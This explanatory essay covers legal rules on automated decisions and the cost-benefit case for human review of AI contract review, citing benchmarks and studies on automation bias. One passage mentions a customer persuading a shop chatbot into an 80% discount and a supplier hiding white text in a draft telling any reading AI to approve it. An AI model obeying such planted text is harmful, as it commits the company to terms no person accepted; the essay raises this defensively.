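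The Court of Justice of the European Union has made it much harder for a company to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "refuse" after the system has produced its answer. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman's loan application on the basis of SCHUFA's score. She asked SCHUFA to give her information about her data and to erase some of it. SCHUFA argued that it had not decided anything, because the bank had made its own decision.

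In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA could have refused to explain the score on the grounds that it had made no decision, and the bank could not have explained a calculation it had never seen. The CJEU did not find that SCHUFA had broken the law. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role and whether an exception applied.

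If the furniture maker buys scores from an agency and its credit controller refuses everyone below 600, the score is effectively the decision. She has a better argument that the decision is hers if she also reads each applicant's payment history and sometimes gives credit to someone with 560. The court did not say how often a reviewer must disagree with a score, and the disagreement rate would be a poor test. If a score is accurate, a careful reviewer may agree with it 98% of the time, and so may one who looks at nothing else. A record of what the reviewer read and why she agreed would be better evidence, though how well such reviewers catch errors is a separate question.

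The UK moved away from the EU's approach in February 2026, when its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced article 22 in the British version of the GDPR. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions solely by automated means if they tell the individual about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. A decision still counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so the safeguards apply even if someone clicks to approve it without reviewing it. The furniture maker could therefore let a system refuse credit to a decorator in Leeds, provided someone is available to reconsider, but it would need one of the EU's exceptions to do the same with a decorator in Lyon.

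### Dismissals in California

California's SB 947, also signed on 30 September 2026 and effective from 1 July 2027, sets a more detailed test for dismissals and discipline. Under the text on GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) page, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system for these decisions. If it relies primarily on a system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the result.

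Suppose the furniture maker has a warehouse in California, and a system recommends dismissing a packer because he scans too few parcels. His scanner has been failing for a month. A manager who talks to his supervisor would probably learn this, and the law would then bar her from using the score. But the statute also lets her corroborate the decision with the data that produced the score. She could compare the score with the scanner's log, find that the numbers match and approve the dismissal. She would have a duty to reject the score if she realised it was misleading, but comparing it with the log would not show her that the scanner was failing.

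National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the statute does not define "primarily relies". An employer might therefore claim that the system played only a minor part. This claim is less attractive because, once a worker has shown that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the statute. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, so the cost of lawsuits may matter more to a large employer.

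Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025, objecting that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and would have applied to independent contractors as well as employees. The law he signed leaves out hiring, promotion and independent contractors, so it does not stop a company from letting a system reject job applicants, although discrimination and privacy laws still apply.

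### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include many systems for recruitment, managing workers and assessing individuals' credit, but not ordinary systems for reviewing supply contracts. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

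These duties do not yet apply. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment. For AI in certain regulated products, such as some machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

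Oversight under the AI Act does not generally require a person to make each decision. A recruitment system could reject applicants by itself while a trained employee monitors it and can intervene. The same arrangement could still breach article 22 of the GDPR, so a company that prepares only for the AI Act may assign someone to supervise decisions that the GDPR requires a person to make.

### When an official has not made up his mind

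Public law can require a human decision even where a private company would already have committed itself. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Federal Court of Australia, 2018), Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to cancel the interest.

An official called Celantano discussed the request with them. He then keyed information into a template, and a computer generated a letter, which he did not read before it went out. The letter, dated 8 December 2014, said the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January and described this as a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said it had not yet decided whether to cancel the interest, and in May 2016 it agreed to cancel only a small part of it.

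All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that this payment would clear the whole debt. Pintarich still lost, two to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich more time to pay, but he had not reached any conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly thought he lacked the power to cancel that much. There was therefore no decision to cancel it, despite what the letter said.

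Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process but thought this was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past" as governments automated more of their work. He would have looked at whether the letter came out of the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Celantano had authority to decide, was handling this request and had deliberately created the letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking. Kerr thought an agency should not be able to disown such a letter by pointing to what its official had privately intended.

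The majority acknowledged that the result might seem unfair, but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted this, given how much officials now depend on automated systems. He also noted that the bank might have lent money it would otherwise have kept. His argument is hard to answer from the recipient's point of view, since a person who receives an official letter cannot know whether its sender thought about it. The majority's rule that a decision needs a mental process could also cause trouble for the government, because a person whose application a computer refused could argue that the agency had not decided it.

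A company could not easily use the majority's reasoning in a contract dispute. If an employee of the furniture maker picks the wrong template and sends a hotel a quote he has not read, contract law goes by what the hotel could reasonably understand from it. The law also attributes a quote to the company when a system generates it without an employee.

One reason for the difference is that a company needs nobody's permission to sell its tables cheaply, while a tax official can cancel interest only under a statute. The Australian statute allowed this if the official was satisfied that certain circumstances existed, such as a delay that was not the taxpayer's fault, and an official who has not considered the matter cannot be satisfied that they exist. Parliament can remove this obstacle by passing a law that lets a computer decide, and Kerr pointed out that Australia's law on registering business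 names already did so.

On appeal, Pintarich also tried to argue that the letter had created a contract, or that the tax office could not go back on a statement he had relied on. The court refused to consider either argument because he had not raised them at the trial, when the tax office could have answered them with evidence. The case therefore leaves open whether a public body can ever be bound by a letter that nobody there meant to send. If the furniture maker receives a letter cancelling interest on its own tax, it should ask a named official to confirm that they have decided the request before it relies on the letter to borrow money.

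## How to sort the remaining legal work

Once the furniture maker has set aside the decisions that the law reserves for people, it still has thousands of contracts, orders and complaints that a system could lawfully handle alone. A lawyer might improve any of them, but the company can't pay her to read them all. In *The rise of AI-generated work for legal teams*, the law firm Lewis Silkin, which offers help with this work, advises legal departments to start by deciding what doesn't need a lawyer. It suggests a short intake form that routes each request by type, risk or value. The advice is sensible, but "risk" combines several things that a company should consider separately.

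### What makes a decision worth reviewing

The most obvious consideration is how much the company could lose, and a contract's price is a poor guide to this. A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, has no price, but it often includes a non-solicitation promise, according to *AI NDA Review*, a guide from GC AI, which sells AI software to in-house lawyers. Such a promise might stop the furniture maker from hiring the other side's joiners for years. Because one bad clause can outweigh everything good in a document, Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, score AI-drafted clauses on nine qualities and go by the worst defect instead of the average.

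A loss matters less if the company can undo the decision. If the system wrongly rejects a supplier's draft, someone can apologise and accept it the next day. A right to cancel within thirty days makes an acceptance almost as easy to undo, but only if somebody notices the error in time.

Some of the loss may fall on people outside the contract. Suppose the system accepts terms that let a delivery firm sell the addresses of the furniture maker's customers. The furniture maker may lose nothing, but its customers never had a chance to object. A company that counts only its own losses will review too few such decisions.

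Systems also tend to make more mistakes with unusual material. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a test in which six AI models had to identify the missing clause in each of 119 recent contracts. They were right 87% of the time overall and 93.6% of the time when the missing clause matched the default, so they must have done worse when it did not. This weakness matters if a company wants AI to spot unusual terms.

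A clear rule makes errors easier to avoid and to find. "Accept a term of up to three years" has one right answer for any contract, while two good lawyers may disagree about "accept a reasonable term". But language models can still misapply a rule that is clear to a person. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) reports that general-purpose models often confirmed that a contract contained a time limit without checking its length, and passed a rule with two conditions when the contract met only one. The benchmark's rankings deserve little weight because LegalOn included its own product, which checked each rule separately while the other models received all the rules at once. These errors are still worth testing for, and clear rules make the testing easier.

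The other side may also try to cause an error. The customer who talked a British shop's chatbot into an 80% discount did it by persistence. A supplier could hide white text in a draft contract telling any AI that reads it to approve it, or learn from experience which wording gets through. In an anonymous guide to automating NDA handling on the website ooligo, the most important checks are in ordinary program code because a hostile draft may get round instructions given to the model.

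### When review pays

Size, reversibility and effects on other people determine how much an error costs. Novelty, unclear rules and manipulation make an error more likely. A company can combine all this in a simple calculation with four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the system makes a serious error on a contract, meaning that it accepts something the company would have refused
- *L* is the average cost of such an error
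- *d* is the share of these errors that a reviewer catches
- *c* is the cost of the review, including the delay

Without review, errors cost the company *p* × *L* per contract on average. With review, it still loses *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* to the errors the reviewer misses, and it also pays *c*. The review therefore prevents losses of *p* × *d* × *L*, and it pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Dividing both sides by *d* × *L* gives a break-even *p* of *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*). If the system makes serious errors more often than that, the company should review the system's work.

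Two of these quantities are easy to get wrong. *p* is lower than the chance that a draft contains a bad clause, because the system will catch many of them. If 10% of drafts contain a bad clause and the system misses 30% of those, *p* is 3%. *L* is lower than the worst possible loss, because most bad clauses never cause trouble. Suppose the company wrongly accepts an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses. If one such mistake in fifty leads to a $10 million claim and the rest cost nothing, *L* is $200,000.

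### Three contracts

The furniture maker signs a confidentiality agreement on its own template before it shows new designs to a workshop, but larger customers insist on using their own version. The company also signs supply contracts with hotel chains. It agrees to cover guests' claims without limit for injuries that its tables cause, because it has insurance for those. It refuses to cover injuries that the hotel's staff cause. An AI system has to distinguish between a promise that covers only injuries caused by the tables and one that also covers injuries caused by staff.

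Every number in this table is invented.

| | Confidentiality agreement, own template | Confidentiality agreement, other side's paper | Supply contract, uncapped indemnity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a serious error (*L*) | $10,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Share a reviewer catches (*d*) | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Cost of review and delay (*c*) | $80 | $210 | $600 |
| Break-even *p* | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
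| Company's estimate of *p* | 0.1% | 3% | 4% |
| Average loss that review prevents | $8 | $420 | $4,800 |
| Does review pay? | No | Yes | Yes |

The three break-even values are fairly close together, because contracts with more at stake also take longer to review. The estimates of *p* differ by a factor of forty, so the sorting here depends mostly on *p*. On the company's own template, the system only has to confirm that the text is unchanged, which ordinary software can do by comparing two documents, but on a contract the other side drafted, the system has to interpret wording that may be new to it.

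The cost of delay can determine whether review is worthwhile. Suppose the $210 consists of $100 for the lawyer's time and $110 for a two-day wait. If a large sale depends on the agreement, the wait might cost $1,000 instead, which would raise the break-even *p* to 7.9%. At an error rate of 3%, review would then cost more than it saves. A review completed the same afternoon would still be worth its cost, so the company should probably try to speed up the review before considering dropping it.

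The company can also choose how thoroughly to review. A ten-minute check of an agreement on the other side's paper might cost $60 and catch 30% of serious errors. It would prevent losses of $180, for a net gain of $120, compared with $210 for the full review. The quick check is therefore the worse choice here, even though its break-even *p* is lower, at 1.0%. Actual catch rates may be lower than those in the table, which would make every review less valuable.

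### How accurate AI is on contracts

To estimate *p*, a company can start with published tests, though they cover quite different tasks. In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) had four AI models look for 41 types of clause in 510 commercial contracts, and compared the answers with experts' annotations. The models missed between 4.5% and 18.0% of the clauses present. When a type of clause was absent, they reported one between 7.7% and 19.1% of the time.

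Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these errors. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest accuracy (89.0%) but missed the most clauses, while Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest (85.6%) and missed the fewest. Gemini would be the better choice for finding indemnities, since missing one is expensive and imagining one only leads to an unnecessary check. For liability caps that protect the company, imagining a clause is the expensive error, because the company then thinks its losses are limited. *ContractEval* (2025), a comparison of 19 models, has a separate measure, called "laziness", for wrongly answering that a contract has no relevant clause.

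Finding a clause is also easier than reporting it correctly. Yadav and Gurugubelli used another AI model to judge the clauses that the four models found, and it marked 51% to 57% of them as wrong in some way. The rate was 65% to 74% for numbers and obligations, and 29% to 35% for dates and deadlines. Most of the errors concerned a clause's scope. The judge was strict and failed extracts that lost an exception or changed the force of an obligation. Nobody gave lawyers the same test, so it is unclear how well a careful person would have done.

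LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025) describes a test in which LegalBenchmarks.ai, a research group, gave 30 drafting tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. Overall, 43.3% of the lawyers' drafts were unreliable. The figure was 30% for the best lawyer, 26.7% for the best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 56% for the worst tool. On high-risk tasks, specialist legal tools included an explicit risk warning in 83% of drafts, general tools in 55% and the lawyers in none, although lawyers may raise their doubts by phone instead of in the draft.

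Lawyers did better than two AI products in an earlier test of redlining (marking changes on a contract), published in February 2025 by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Vals set 20 questions and scored the answers against 69 requirements. The lawyers, who did not know they were in a study, failed 20.3% of the requirements, and Vincent AI failed 46.4%. Vals gives two different results for the other product, Harvey, which imply that it failed either 35.0% or 40.6%. In one task, the lawyers easily found the only new paragraph in a marked-up agreement. Harvey found it too but also reported changes that nobody had made, and Vincent could not tell the new text from the old.

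The results were closer when Vals asked 30 questions about extracting information from documents. Lawyers scored 71.1%, against 75.1% for Harvey and 73.2% for a third product, CoCounsel. Even there, none of the tools found all three disclaimers of warranty in one contract. Vendors could withdraw their products before publication, so the published scores may overstate how well the industry's products perform. But the products have since had twenty months to improve.

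Ivo's *Contract Review Comparison* suggests that AI has since caught up on redlining, but Ivo sells the product that did well. A lawyer with eight years' experience, Ivo's product and Claude for Word each marked up 19 contracts, and three other lawyers scored the results without knowing who had produced them. The lawyer scored 4.56 out of 10, Ivo 4.52 and Claude 3.50. One lawyer's score is weak evidence about lawyers in general, and the low scores suggest that the judges were very demanding or that none of the work was especially good.

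Models also do worse on some narrow tasks than their general reputation suggests. *ContractScrub* tests whether models can do the final proofreading of a contract, which includes catching misused definitions and wrong cross-references. Only one leading model found more than 60% of the errors on average. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) tests ten open models, which a company can run on its own computers. The best was right 81.2% of the time on questions about what a contract says, but scored 5.7% below a specialist model trained for the task.

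In 2018, LawGeex's AI software and 20 American lawyers reviewed five confidentiality agreements. The software was 94% accurate and the lawyers averaged 85%, according to Above the Law's *Study Confirms* (2018). Legal Futures reported that the best lawyers beat the software (*AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers*). In late 2023, the legal-technology company Onit ran a study called *Better Call GPT*, as Law360 reported. According to *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), a follow-up to that study, the language models matched or exceeded the accuracy of junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers.

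None of these results gives a company its *p*. Preference surveys are the least useful for estimating it. Stanford (2026) reports that 16 law professors preferred AI answers to other professors' answers in 75% of blind comparisons, but the task was tutoring students in contract law. A miss rate is more useful, because the company can multiply it by the share of its own contracts that contain a bad term. If that share is 10%, the miss rates that Yadav and Gurugubelli found imply a *p* between 0.45% and 1.8%, before counting clauses that the system finds but misreads. The furniture maker's break-even value for agreements on the other side's paper is 1.5%, so whether review pays for itself could depend on which model the company chooses.

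### Where the rule fails

The rule treats each contract separately, but a system can make the same mistake in every contract it handles. Suppose the furniture maker signs 5,000 agreements a year on its own template. If *p* is 0.1% and errors are independent, about five agreements go wrong and the company loses $50,000. Now suppose that 0.1% is the chance that a software update makes the system misread all of them. The average loss is still $50,000, but it comes from a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50 million.

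Reviewing a few contracts is then worth far more than the rule implies, because a reviewer who finds the error once can correct it everywhere. If she catches 80% of errors and her lapses are independent, she would miss the same error in all three contracts she reviewed less than 1% of the time. The company should therefore check a few agreements on its own template after every update, though reviewing them all would waste money.

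A second AI model is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because models tend to make mistakes on the same contracts. In *Generative Gap Filling*, all six models were right on 87 of the 119 contracts, compared with about 52 if their errors had been independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.54. With that correlation, two models that are each wrong on 13% of contracts would both be wrong on about 7.8%, compared with 1.7% if their errors were independent.

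The rule also treats a rare disaster like a moderate, regular expense. The $200,000 average for the hotel contracts comes from forty-nine mistakes that cost nothing and one that costs $10 million. Suppose the furniture maker is worth $4 million, and its system improves until *p* is 0.2%. Review would then cost $600 per contract and prevent an average loss of $240, so under the rule the company would drop it. But if the company signs 100 of these contracts a year without review, it has about a 1 in 250 chance each year of an error that bankrupts it. Review reduces that to about 1 in 625. Paying a net $360 per contract for that reduction looks like a reasonable purchase of insurance. The company should keep prior approval for any commitment whose worst outcome it could not survive, whatever the average loss.

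Nobody knows *p* for a new kind of contract, and measuring it can take hundreds of contracts. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 1%, the company must check about 300 contracts and find no serious errors. To be as confident that *p* is below 0.5%, the break-even value for the hotel contracts, it must check about 600 and again find none. The company may sign 300 confidentiality agreements in a month, but if it signs 100 hotel contracts a year, the second test would take six years, and by then it would probably be using a different model. Contracts with the most at stake are often too rare for the company to measure *p*, so it has little choice but to keep reviewing them.

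Past results can also stop being useful when the legal team changes its position. If the team stops accepting a clause, the system may go on approving it under the old instructions. The ooligo guide recommends checking everything by hand for a month after a significant change to the playbook.

### Systems that hand over when unsure

The calculation so far gives every contract of the same type the same *p*, although some are harder than others. Computer scientists use the term selective prediction for systems that answer the easy cases and decline the hard ones. In 1970, C. K. Chow set out the basic rule that a machine should decline to answer when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of declining. Handing a contract to a reviewer costs *c* and prevents a share *d* of the expected loss. The system should therefore hand over a contract when its chance of a serious error on that contract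 exceeds the break-even *p*, which is *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*). For contracts drafted by the other side, where the break-even *p* is 1.5%, the system should act alone only if it is at least 98.5% likely to avoid a serious error.

The company can find a workable threshold by checking past contracts. Suppose lawyers check 1,000 agreements drafted by other companies and rank them by the confidence the system reported. This number is also invented.

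| Reported confidence | Agreements | Serious errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 600 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Fairly high | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| Fairly low | 100 | 3 | 3.0% |
| Lowest | 100 | 24 | 24.0% |

The error rate is above 1.5% only in the bottom two rows, so the company should review those 200 agreements. That costs $42,000 and prevents losses of $378,000, for a net gain of $336,000. Reviewing all 1,000 would prevent losses of $420,000 but cost $210,000, for a net gain of $210,000.

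Researchers call the share of cases that the system handles alone its coverage, which is 80% here. Increasing coverage to 90% would add a hundred agreements with an error rate of 3%, twice the break-even value, so those agreements should stay with the lawyer. The average error rate would still be only 0.7% at 90% coverage, but that average includes 600 very easy agreements.

Each row has so few errors that chance could easily have changed some of the counts. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv showed in 2017 how to allow for this by choosing a threshold that keeps the error rate on accepted cases below a set limit with high probability. Their guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to choose the threshold, which may not be true once a supplier changes its standard terms.

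For this method, reported confidence only has to rank the contracts usefully. The company measures the real error rates through its own checks, so the system doesn't have to be calibrated, meaning right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. A company that uses the reported number directly takes a bigger risk. The ooligo guide prevents automatic approval when the model's confidence is below 0.7. If 0.7 really meant a 30% chance of a serious error, this threshold would make sense at the furniture maker's review costs only where an error costs $1,000 or less. The number probably corresponds to a different error rate, but the company can't know which without checking.

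The system's confidence is also unreliable when it receives the wrong type of contract. The same guide warns that a services agreement sent to its NDA system would produce "confident output against the wrong checklist". A separate check on the contract type can catch this even when the model's confidence is high.

Selective prediction is based on how likely the system is to be wrong. Learning to defer, which David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel developed in a 2018 paper, also takes into account how well the person would do. The system learns from past cases that include its answers and the person's, then hands over new cases where the person is likely to do better. In terms of the review rule, it estimates both *p* and *d* for each contract.

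The drafting test that LawNext describes shows why this could help. One task required details from templates, term sheets, emails and a screenshot, and only a lawyer extracted the parties' details completely. In another, every AI tool correctly copied a 10% penalty while one lawyer typed 9%. A system should therefore hand the first kind of task to a lawyer even when fairly confident, and keep the second even when slightly unsure. To learn which tasks to hand over, it would need data from many contracts that lawyers had decided without seeing its answers, and that data would go out of date whenever the model or the lawyers changed. A small legal department would probably do better with a few written triggers.

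### Three lanes for confidentiality agreements

Confidentiality agreements are a natural place to try all this, because companies sign many of them and most are similar. GC AI recommends sorting them into three lanes:

- **Standard approval:** The agreement is on the company's own template, protects both sides and has no changes. The AI confirms that it matches, and the employee responsible for the deal signs it without a lawyer.
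- **Counsel review:** The agreement is on the other side's paper but is routine, with a handful of changes. The AI checks the clauses and proposes a response, and a lawyer spends ten minutes confirming it.
- **Full review:** The agreement has an unusual or hostile term, or protects only one side when the company is the one sharing secrets. A person reviews it, using the AI's list of issues as a starting point.

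The first two lanes match the furniture maker's two kinds of confidentiality agreement. In the standard lane, the employee's signature adds little legal protection because she probably can't judge the clauses, but she can confirm that the company's name is right and that the company wants the deal. In the middle lane, a lawyer who spends ten minutes confirming an answer may catch fewer errors than one who reads the agreement properly. GC AI claims that the ten-minute check replaces an hour's work, but it sells the software and gives no error rates for any lane.

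The scheme also needs a playbook to settle borderline cases. GC AI's guide lists a five-year limit on protecting trade secrets as a reason for full review, but elsewhere calls a fixed period for trade secrets standard. It also doesn't specify who should handle the full reviews. The ooligo guide sends its most serious cases to the general counsel, including any agreement with a clause that the playbook prohibits, whatever the AI recommended. It sends agreements from unknown companies to a lawyer even if every clause looks acceptable.

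A company can speed up this work and still have a person review every agreement. In *AI 56* (2026), the training company Multiverse reports that its legal staff used to spend an hour on each NDA written on a customer's template, and that turnaround took one to three days. An AI agent now checks each one against the playbook first, and the staff review its work. The paralegal who built the system says turnaround has fallen from 72 hours to five minutes. That seems too short to include much human review, so it may measure only the AI's part.

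A company that lets some agreements through without a lawyer needs to check that the sorting works. The ooligo guide sets a target to reach within sixty days: a person would have approved 99% of the automatically approved agreements unchanged. It suggests checking ten approvals a week, chosen from those with confidence below 0.85. That gives about 85 in sixty days, and even if all 85 were fine, the true error rate could still be about 3.5%. The sample also leaves out every approval with higher confidence, so it can't reveal mistakes among them. The company should add a random sample of all its automatic approvals.

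## What human review catches, and what it costs

The furniture maker assumed in its calculation that a lawyer catches 60% to 80% of the serious errors in the contracts she reviews. The case for review depends on those percentages, but nobody measured them. If she caught only 6%, reviewing a hotel contract would cost $600 and prevent an average loss of $480.

Two problems can lower the rate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily and disregard information that contradicts it. Approval fatigue is the loss of care that comes from approving many requests in a row, almost all of them harmless. Either can occur without the other. A lawyer may accept a wrong AI summary on her first contract of the day because it is well written, or, after a day of approving contracts, miss a clause in one that involved no AI.

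Rules for lawyers mostly take careful review for granted. In *From Process to Evidence* (2026), James Bryan Williams of a New York appeals court examined the state's rules and guidance on AI for lawyers and judges. He found that they repeatedly call for human review, although no body of evidence exists on how often lawyers catch AI errors. Legal departments seldom have their own figures either. At a workshop for 60 general counsel and senior legal-operations leaders, half of the teams did not track error rates at all, according to Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Moving from Adoption to Responsible Impact* (2026). ABA Journal's *Nearly half of in-house legal professionals report internal conflict because of AI* reports a survey in which two-thirds of legal professionals had overridden or corrected legal information from AI, but the survey could not capture errors they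 did not notice.

### Court files and law students

The best evidence on human review in law comes from debt cases in Los Angeles. A court can grant a default judgment against a defendant who never responds, but its staff must first check that the creditor's papers meet more than a dozen legal requirements. They have about four minutes for each file, which averages 55 pages. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, a defect such as an expired time limit should have prevented the judgment, and in another 10% the creditor should have received less. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had a defect that should have blocked judgment, and the court rejected none of those six.

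These reviewers were not checking AI output, so automation bias cannot explain the result. Four minutes for 55 pages probably can.

The researchers then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 files to review. Half the reviews came from students working alone, and half from students who saw recommendations from an assistant built on GPT-4.1, now an old model, with links to the passages it relied on.

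| What the defect should have led to | Reviews of files with the defect | Students alone caught | Students with the assistant caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% |
| A smaller judgment | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| An amended filing | 44 | 86% | 89% |

The assistant also reduced false alarms. Students working alone wrongly found a defect that should block judgment in 18% of sound files, compared with 9% for those using the assistant. Students with the assistant also spent about a quarter less time on each requirement. They caught most of its mistakes, but sometimes followed a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right. They were 91% accurate when checking whether the creditor had requested more than it originally claimed, while the assistant alone was 93% accurate.

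Catch rates between 61% and 94% make the furniture maker's assumptions look reasonable, but there were few defects and the conditions were good. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes for each file. When time ran out, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied, which probably lowered the catch rate more for the unaided group, who were slower. A lawyer with people waiting to see her may do worse than either group.

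### When the reviewer sees a wrong answer

The Los Angeles assistant was at least 87% accurate on every requirement. Experiments in medicine show how much people's accuracy can fall when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%.

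*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted.

Lawyers can check an AI's work more easily than radiologists, who must interpret an image, because they can compare the AI's summary of a clause with the clause itself. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations from the AI do not reliably help. That fits the better results in Los Angeles, where one click took the student to the original page. A contract tool should therefore show the clause beside its recommendation. An explanation of why the clause is acceptable may only make a wrong recommendation more persuasive.

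Links to the text don't show what the system left out. Williams argues that nothing in an output points to an omission, so the reviewer can find it only by redoing the work. This may be one reason why reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has often taken longer than doing the work directly, as Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* notes. Its author, who worked on a trial of legal AI, thinks newer evidence favours lawyers who use it. A playbook makes some omissions easier to spot because the lawyer can check for each clause on the list, but it won't help if the system mentions an indemnity and leaves out the half-sentence that makes it unlimited.

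Automation bias is a particular problem for escalation, because the contracts that reach a person are the ones on which the system is least reliable. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on general questions. The 122 questions on which a model had low confidence went to people, and the model's answers to 76 of them were wrong. People who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The company should consider hiding the system's recommendation on an escalated contract until the lawyer has recorded her own view. Rosenthal (2026), in *How to Set Standards So AI Tools Don't Replace Human Legal Judgment*, recommends a similar order, in which the lawyer reaches a conclusion first and then asks the AI what she has missed.

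Removing the AI would not make review reliable either. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, examined more than 3,000 contracts filed with the US securities regulator and found drafting errors in 60% of them. Spellbook's *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors* cites a loan agreement that gave its limit as $1,560,000 in words and $1,750,000 in figures. Most of the errors were less serious, and Canadian Lawyer's *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors* gives an average rate of 3% for high-risk issues. Spellbook counted only errors that survived into the filed contracts, so its figures don't show what share of errors reviewers caught.

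### When it makes sense to check less

A lawyer who reads less carefully as the system improves may be acting sensibly. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If it takes κ minutes on average to find an error that is there, a reviewer who reads for *V* minutes finds it with probability

1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

Suppose κ is 30 minutes for a serious error in a contract. A 48-minute review then catches 80% of such errors, a 20-minute review catches 49%, and a four-minute review catches 12%. The formula assumes steady attention and a reviewer with no idea where the error is, so a good list of risky clauses should raise these percentages.

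Lijo then asks how long a reviewer should read if she wants to minimise the total time, including the time it takes to deal with errors she misses. Checking stops being worthwhile when the system's error rate falls below

κ ÷ (*c* − *R*)

where *c* is the cost in minutes of an error that escapes and *R* is the cost of fixing one that she finds. In his example κ is 5, *c* is 600 and *R* is 10, so the threshold is 0.85%. Above it, the best reading time is κ times the natural logarithm of the error rate divided by the threshold.

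If the system's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, a reviewer who follows the formula spends about 11 fewer minutes reading each draft, so the share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85%. That share falls only once the system's error rate drops below the threshold.

Trusting the system too much does more harm than trusting it too little. If the reviewer in Lijo's example believes errors are ten times rarer than they are, she saves about 12 minutes on a typical draft but adds 33.5 minutes to the total once someone has dealt with the extra errors. If she believes they are ten times more common than they are, she wastes about 7 minutes. A reviewer who is unsure should therefore be too suspicious rather than too trusting.

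Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, so the result is not direct evidence about lawyers. Each brief contained nine figures, and the reviewer checked seven fewer of them when he told it that errors were a tenth as common as they really were. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

### How a queue forms

Review also delays contracts, and the delay grows much faster than the workload. Suppose the furniture maker has one lawyer who can clear ten contracts a day, or one every 48 minutes in an eight-hour day. The average time from a contract's arrival to its approval, in days, is

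time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

This standard result from queueing theory describes the long-run average. It assumes that contracts arrive at random, that review times follow an exponential distribution, that the lawyer reviews contracts in the order they arrive, and that none are withdrawn.

| Contracts arriving each day | Average time | Average time if 30% no longer need the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
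| 8 | 0.5 days | 0.23 days |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 0.30 days |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 0.33 days |

The lawyer can clear ten contracts a day in every row. But contracts sometimes arrive in bunches, and when an average of 9.9 arrive each day, she has almost no spare time to catch up. The ten-day average is more useful as a warning about working this close to capacity than as a forecast, because a queue that started empty would take years to approach it, and someone would complain about the delays before then.

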